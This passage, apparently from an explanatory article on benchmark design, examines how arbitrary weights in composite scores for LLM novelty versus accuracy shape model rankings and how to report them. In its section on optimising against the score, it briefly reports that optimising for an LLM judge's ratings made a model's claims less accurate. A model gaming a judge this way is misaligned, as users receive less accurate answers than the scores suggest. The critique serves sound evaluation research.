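| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 55.9% | 64.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6% | 59.4% | 62.3% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1% | 53.7% | 45.5% |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 55.3% | 56.1% |

GPT-4o's descriptions, which helped most on average, raised the scores of six of the seven models. But accurate facts from PubChem, a public database of chemicals, gave a higher score than GPT-4o's descriptions for six of the seven. (PubChem covered only 88% of the molecules, so the comparison is not exact.)

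The exception, Falcon3-Mamba, is the study's main example of hallucination helping. But its best score, 53.7%, is only slightly better than guessing. With the structure alone it scored 44.1%, so reversing all its answers would have given 55.9%, more than it scored with the hallucinated descriptions. The test sets were also small. One had only 11 molecules with the property in question, which gives its scores a standard error of about 9 points.

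The study doesn't show that falsehood caused the gains. The descriptions could contain true statements as well as false ones, and any extra text about chemistry might help a weak model. The researchers didn't compare each description with a corrected version or with irrelevant text of the same length, which they would have needed to do to separate these effects. When they varied the temperature at which one model wrote its descriptions, the least factual descriptions led to the lowest score, although the differences were small.

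Yuan and colleagues also collected 18,872 descriptions that had led Falcon3-Mamba to a correct and more confident answer, and found that 85% contained errors about the molecule's structure. This does not show that the errors helped, since they may have been just as common in descriptions that led to wrong answers.

### Protein "hallucination"

In protein design, "hallucination" is a method that Anishchenko, Baker and colleagues introduced in a 2021 *Nature* paper. A program starts with a random sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a neural network predicts the shape it would fold into. The program then makes small changes to the sequence and tends to keep those that make the predicted shape more definite. After many rounds, this produces a new sequence that should fold into a stable protein.

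The team then made 129 of these proteins in bacteria, and 27 behaved in laboratory tests as their predicted shapes implied. The sequences were proposals rather than statements of fact, so a sequence that failed was not a false claim. The method's success is therefore no reason to give a language model credit for saying something untrue.

### Where checking is cheap and reliable

A user who can check answers almost perfectly can seek novelty without giving any credit for errors. Mathematics comes closest to this, because a program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language.

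On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that mathematicians had long conjectured that a computer could multiply two matrices almost as fast as it could write down their entries. The exponent would then be 2, meaning about n² steps for matrices with n rows and columns. The proof shows that the exponent is 9/4, so the conjecture is false. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, which anyone can check by computer.

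A judge that compared this answer with expert opinion might well have marked it wrong. Lean checks the reasoning instead, so it can accept a surprising result and still reject a false one. Within two weeks of the release, the auditors at Go Check Yourself had rebuilt all 592 files of the Lean proof and run them through two separate checking programs, both of which accepted it, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

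A check this reliable brings d close to 1 in the formula, so defective ideas do little harm beyond the time spent checking them. A user can then ask for the boldest ideas and discard the failures. However, someone still has to translate the proof into Lean and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one.

Lean also doesn't measure the value of the results it verifies. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed a second important result inside the matrix proof, and that two outside mathematicians found it. The result shows that the number of operations a circuit needs to decide whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than in proportion to the list's length. Earlier proofs for problems of this kind had shown only that the number grows at least in proportion to the length. A score based only on whether a proof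 passes Lean would have given this result no more credit than any routine step.

### Fiction and scientific hypotheses

In fiction, a factual error often does no harm. If H is 0 in the example, A beats B by 200 to 120 without any check, so if A's only defects are factual, a writer who wants plots should choose it. A plot that contradicts itself or ignores the writer's instructions is still defective, and the writer loses time reading it. A historical novelist may also care about dates, and a thriller that presents a dangerous dose of a real drug as safe could hurt someone. For most stories, though, a score should deduct points for incoherence and ignored instructions, and leave out factual accuracy.

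Scientific hypotheses are harder because errors matter and checking them properly is slow. Si and colleagues paid their participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review, which comes to about $2,800 per idea, excluding computing costs. In the earlier study, each untested idea had two to four reviews, at $25 per review.

If every idea needs a full check before use, A's ideas are worth checking only if a check deducts less than 1.7 points per idea, and B's only if it deducts less than 1.1. If a check deducts 5 points, checking every idea produces a net loss with either model, so the user first needs a quick way to pick out a smaller group in which more than half of the ideas are good. Novelty ratings are a poor way to do this, since the AI ideas in the two studies were rated more novel but lost their lead once researchers tried them.

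A user who can run only a few full checks may reasonably accept less novelty if the ideas are sounder. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores research ideas from 0 to 5 separately for novelty and soundness, meaning the rigour of the reasoning and methods. GPT-5 on its own scored 2.53 for novelty and 2.87 for soundness, while SciPIP, an idea-generating system based on GPT-5, scored 2.27 and 3.24. SciPIP might suit a laboratory with room for two experiments a year, and plain GPT-5 might suit a team that can run hundreds of quick tests on a computer. But LLMs gave these scores too, before anyone had tried the ideas.

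A full check may also be getting easier to run. In 2025, Si and colleagues hoped that AI agents would eventually carry out research ideas without human help, but thought the agents of the time were too unreliable. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Where they can now run the experiments well, a user can test more ideas and choose a model that takes more risks.

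## How to tell whether a weight is arbitrary

A weight reflects what someone values, so no test can prove it right. But readers can check whether a benchmark's makers disclosed the weight, gave a reason for it, and chose it before they saw the results. A weight can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two.

### Reasons, disclosure and timing

*Classification of Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using a Novel Weighted Metric* (Raghava, 2024), a student paper, gives one of its measures a weight without a reason that supports it. The paper's metric adds up six weighted measures of how closely an answer matches a reference answer, and classes the answer as a hallucination if the total is 0.5 or less. In the text, similarity of meaning has a weight of 0.6, and F1, which measures overlap in wording, has a weight of 0.1. In the formula, those weights are 0.5 and 0.3, and all six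 sum to 1.1. Raghava justifies both of F1's weights by its balance of precision and recall, which doesn't explain why the weight should be 0.1 rather than 0.3, or the reverse.

Better-documented benchmarks come with better reasons for their weights, but these often support only weighting one quality above another, not a specific number. Yang and colleagues' reason for setting the novelty weight (w1) to 0.6 in the Intelligent-Fidelity Score (IFS) would also fit 0.55 or 0.75. Yet a defective answer cancels out nine times as many intelligent hallucinations at 0.55 as at 0.75.

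A benchmark needs to disclose how it rescales its components as well as how it weights them, because both affect the exchange rate between components. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) says that people can misuse a composite to support a policy they favour if its construction isn't transparent. It also recommends composites that readers can break down into their components.

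Even with full disclosure, few readers will work out the exchange rate themselves. In 2010 the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, switched from an average to a kind of product, in which the exchange rate depends on a country's scores. The economist Martin Ravallion argued that most users wouldn't realize how far this had reduced the weight on life expectancy in poor countries, and that the index should make its trade-offs explicit.

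Timing matters because it is easy to find a respectable reason for a weight after seeing the scores. Suppose model A is more novel, model B is more accurate, and they tie at a novelty weight of 0.43. A's developer could publish a ranking at 0.5, which puts A first, and explain that both qualities matter equally. B's developer could publish one at 0.4, which puts B first, and explain that accuracy should come first. Neither reason is bad, so a reader needs to know whether the developer chose the weight before seeing the scores.

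Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report in *Plausible but Not Valid* that they fixed their weights before sending any model a question, and they include the locked plan in the project's files. A dated entry in a public registry would be stronger evidence, since it wouldn't rely on the researchers' own records. They explain that they gave two components the largest weights because those are the least noisy, and another the smallest because it is hard to measure precisely. This is sensible if the aim is a stable ranking, but how precisely a quality can be measured has little to do with how much it matters. By the same logic, a benchmark could give serious medical errors a low weight because they are rare and therefore hard to measure precisely.

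### Testing whether the weights decide the ranking

An arbitrary weight does little harm if other sensible weights lead to the same ranking. The simplest test is to recompute the ranking with a few alternatives, such as equal weights or the original weights with one component left out. A more thorough test is to recompute it with hundreds of randomly drawn sets of weights. The OECD guide also recommends varying the rescaling, the formula and the choice of components.

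A rank correlation summarizes how much the order changes. It is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. Someone who only wants the best model will learn more from the share of weightings under which each model comes first.

For HIC-Bench, the break-even weights determine how often each model ranks first. If every w1 from 0 to 1 is equally likely, DeepSeek-R1 comes first 50% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 26%, Qwen2.5-72B 17%, GPT-4o 7%, and the other two models 0%.

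However, the shares depend on the range of weights. Suppose a tester stays closer to the default by multiplying 0.6 and 0.4 by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, then rescaling them to sum to 1. R1 then comes first about 81% of the time and last about 10%. The 50% and 81% figures show how often R1 comes first under a particular way of drawing weights, not the probability that it is the best model, so a tester should report the range along with the result.

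### Three rankings from 2026

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether eight models switch from reporting expert opinion to giving a view of their own when the prompt invites them to. The score has three main components:

- the increase in sentences that take a stance, with a weight of 0.5
- the change in the answer's overall meaning, with a weight of 0.3
- the increase in phrases such as "I think", with a weight of 0.2.

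A model can score up to 25% higher for taking consistent positions. Liu and Ren gave the most weight to sentences that take a stance because they are the hardest to fake. They gave the least weight to "I think" because any model can add it without changing its answer.

DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with 0.805, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.782, Gemma-3-27B with 0.781 and GLM-5 with 0.690. Liu and Ren then recomputed the ranking under other rules. Eight models form 28 pairs, so each value of tau can be converted to the number of pairs that swapped places.

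| Scoring rule | Kendall's tau | Pairs swapped | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.93 | 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Stance sentences raised to 0.7 | 0.93 | 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Change in meaning raised to 0.4 | 0.93 | 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| No bonus for consistency | 0.86 | 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Stance sentences only | 0.79 | 3 | Gemma-3-27B |
| "I think" phrases only | 0.64 | 5 | Gemma-3-27B |
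| Change in meaning only | 0.21 | 11 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

The same four models stayed on top under every rule that combined the components, but Liu and Ren call the order of the top three an artefact of the weights and decline to name a winner. DeepSeek's lead looks more stable than that in their table, where it lost first place only when a single component made up the whole score. But every combined rule gave change in meaning a weight of at least 0.2. If that weight falls below about 0.17 and the other two keep their proportions, Gemma comes first.

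There is a good case for giving change in meaning a lower weight, because Liu and Ren say that they measured it between the wrong pair of prompts and that it may partly reflect answers drifting off topic. Correcting this flaw could change the winner. The top three models also have overlapping margins of error, so the data couldn't reliably separate them even if everyone agreed on the weights.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 LLMs the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, had them fill in the same questionnaires, and ranked them by how closely the patterns in their answers matched those of 263 people. Weighting the score's five components equally barely changed the ranking. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.99, and four of the top five models stayed in the top five. When only two components counted, the correlations between questions and the consistency of the answers,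 the rank correlation fell to 0.50.

The alternative weighting uses only two of the five components. Its correlation of 0.50 with the original shows that the components rank the models differently, so a researcher who cares only about those two shouldn't rely on the overall ranking. It also shows that weights fixed in advance can still produce a ranking that changes easily when the weights change. It doesn't show that the original weights were bad, because the alternative ignores the other three components.

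Some of the study's other conclusions depended less on the weights. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the LLMs with a simple statistical program that imitates patterns in survey data. When the program was trained on data from all 263 people, it beat every LLM under all four sets of weights. When it was trained only on data from people outside the test sample, the winner depended on the weights. With the original weights, the program scored 0.82 and the best LLM scored 0.81. With more weight on group differences and on how attitudes affect work performance, the LLM led 0.80 to 0.70.

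A high overall correlation can also hide large changes in parts of the ranking. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for language technology, such as text collections, models, tests and dictionaries. They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights, changing each of the six weights by up to 50%. Among the 4,559 languages with a score above zero, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.989 with the original, and the lowest was 0.955.

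This stability holds near the top but not lower down. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of draws, the typical range of ranks was 17 places for languages that scored above 50 and 514 places for those between 0 and 10. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.959 overall but 0.220 among the languages that originally scored between 10 and 20, so they almost completely reshuffled that group. Massoud and Ahmadi sensibly treat individual ranks below a score of 50 as only indicative.

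The overall correlation is high partly because the index compares languages such as English with languages that have a single dictionary, and no reasonable weights would reverse that order. Some components also nearly duplicate each other. Languages with many text collections tend to be covered by many models (a correlation of 0.91), so moving weight between these two components changes little. When a benchmark compares a few strong models on novelty and accuracy, the gaps between models are smaller and its components may rank the models differently, so the correlation of 0.989 for languages is no reason to expect the benchmark's ranking to be as stable.

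### Optimising against the score

A benchmark's makers can also influence results by using its ratings to improve the answers. Yang and colleagues did this with their Dynamic Hallucination Prompt, which shows a model a good and a bad example. LLM judges rate the model's answers as it works through the tasks, and highly rated answers replace the good example in later prompts.

The paper describes the selection of the good example in two ways. The main text uses the IFS, while the algorithm uses the total of the ratings for originality, feasibility and value. The algorithm makes more sense, because the IFS can't distinguish between two intelligent hallucinations when a single answer can only score 0.6, 0.4 or 0 at the default weights. In both versions, LLM ratings guide the prompts and then determine the final result.

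| Model and prompt | Intelligent | Defective | IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, strict | 9.6% | 1.3% | 0.414 |
| GPT-4o, strict with examples | 12.4% | 0.1% | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o, relaxed | 18.6% | 0.5% | 0.435 |
| GPT-4o, relaxed with examples | 21.1% | 0.3% | 0.441 |
| GPT-4o-mini, strict | 2.9% | 5.0% | 0.386 |
| GPT-4o-mini, strict with examples | 5.5% | 0.9% | 0.407 |
| GPT-4o-mini, relaxed | 8.3% | 2.6% | 0.406 |
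| GPT-4o-mini, relaxed with examples | 11.1% | 1.7% | 0.415 |

The examples raised the score in all four comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's defective answers fell from 50 in 1,000 to 9, a drop much too large to be chance. It may well be a real improvement, since many of the benchmark's defects are answers that don't address the question, and a good example shows the model how to address it.

The rise in intelligent hallucinations is harder to interpret. The judges may have rated an answer highly for its ideas or for its style, and a model that imitates the answer can pick up either. GPT-4o was also one of the two judges, so it was imitating answers that it had helped to choose. Yang and Shi's experiment showed that optimising for a judge's ratings can even make a model's claims less accurate.

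Yang and colleagues' human review can't settle the matter because it covered only answers to the strict prompt without examples. The examples also came from earlier questions in the same test. This is a less serious problem than showing the model the answers, but it means the method wasn't tested on a separate set of tasks.

An independent test would use half of the tasks to choose the examples, then keep those examples fixed for scoring on the other half. New judges would rate the answers, preferably including people who didn't know which prompt produced each one. A smaller gain with new tasks would mean that the examples had suited the old tasks, while a smaller gain with new judges would mean that it had depended on the old judges' taste. The test should also include a prompt with randomly chosen examples, because any example might help a model keep to the question.

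The relaxed prompt is a useful comparison because it involves no selection by the judges. For GPT-4o, it raised the IFS by 0.021, twice as much as adding examples to the strict prompt did. For GPT-4o-mini, the two changes had almost the same effect. A developer could therefore get much of the improvement without optimising against the score.

### Whether arbitrary weights can be avoided

The most common defence of a debatable weight is that every ranking needs one, which is true when neither of two models dominates the other. A user who picks one of them has implicitly decided how much error to accept for the extra novelty, even without a formula. But a benchmark's makers don't have to decide this for everyone. They can publish the component scores, show which models dominate others, and let users weigh the components themselves to compare the rest. The OECD guide quotes a description of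 people who would not combine the components into one score, mainly because they see the weighting as arbitrary. The guide itself doesn't take sides, and says that a composite is justified by its fitness for a purpose and its acceptance by peers.

Equal weights are a choice too. In the IFS, only defects count when w1 is 0.5, so a user who picked equal weights to be even-handed would get a ranking that ignored creativity. In other formulas, the effect of equal weights depends on the scale of each component.

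Another option is to fit the weights to human ratings, as Wang and colleagues did for the novelty score in LigBench. This score combines an LLM's rating of an idea with a measure of how much the idea differs from published papers. They tried several weights and kept the one that agreed best with people:

| Weight on difference from published papers | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 |
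| 0.3 | 0.689 |
| 0.5 | 0.712 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.724 |
| 0.9 | 0.718 |
| 1 | 0.698 |

Combining the two measures clearly seems better than using the LLM's rating alone, but the best weight is less certain. The correlations at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 differ by at most 0.012, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for them. With a different group of raters, 0.5 or 0.9 could easily have had the highest correlation.

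Fitting the weight to raters' overall scores gives a reason for choosing it and makes it harder for developers to pick a convenient number. But the weight then depends on the judgment of the raters, who may be wrong or may want something different from the user. In Si and colleagues' first study, reviewers' overall scores for research ideas followed novelty closely and feasibility hardly at all. Weights fitted to those scores would have strongly favoured novelty, but the more novel AI ideas lost their lead once researchers tried them.

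Fitting weights to a measured outcome avoids relying on raters' taste, but someone still has to choose the outcome. Massoud and Ahmadi fitted separate weights for several language tasks. Nearly all the weight went to the number of models that cover a language when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it was spread over four components for translation. In the four tasks with usable results, the fitted composite predicted performance less well than the best single component. For translation, the composite's correlation with performance was 0.37, compared with 0.49 for the best component. A user with one task in mind may therefore do better with one relevant measurement than with any set of weights.

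### How to report a weighted score

A good report lets readers see why the makers chose a weight and what would happen if they disagreed with it. Suppose a firm wants to choose between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o as a source of ideas, using HIC-Bench's results. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, write down the exchange rate and the reason for it, with a date. Suppose the firm estimates that a good idea gains it €1,000 and that a defective one, after the usual checks, loses it €3,000. One defect then cancels out three good ideas. The firm should also fix the formula, the ends of any scales and the alternative weights it will test.
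2. Report the components separately. In 1,000 answers, V3 gave 134 intelligent hallucinations and 32 defective answers, and GPT-4o gave 96 and 13.
3. Give the uncertainty. V3's lead of 38 intelligent hallucinations has a standard error of about 16, and its excess of 19 defects has one of about 7.
4. State the exchange rate next to the weight. Three good ideas per defect corresponds to a w1 of 0.57 in the IFS, but few readers could guess the exchange rate from that number.
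5. Give the break-even point. These two models tie at two good ideas per defect, so GPT-4o is ahead at three.

At this exchange rate, GPT-4o leads by 3 × 19 − 38, or 19 good ideas per 1,000 answers. The standard error is about 26, so the firm should report that the test doesn't show which model is better and choose on other grounds, such as price. If the firm had estimated a loss of €10,000 per defect, GPT-4o would lead by 152 with a standard error of about 72, which is reasonable evidence in its favour.

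The firm should also publish the rating of each answer if it can. Other users could then apply their own weights and check whether a few tasks or one lenient judge produced the result.
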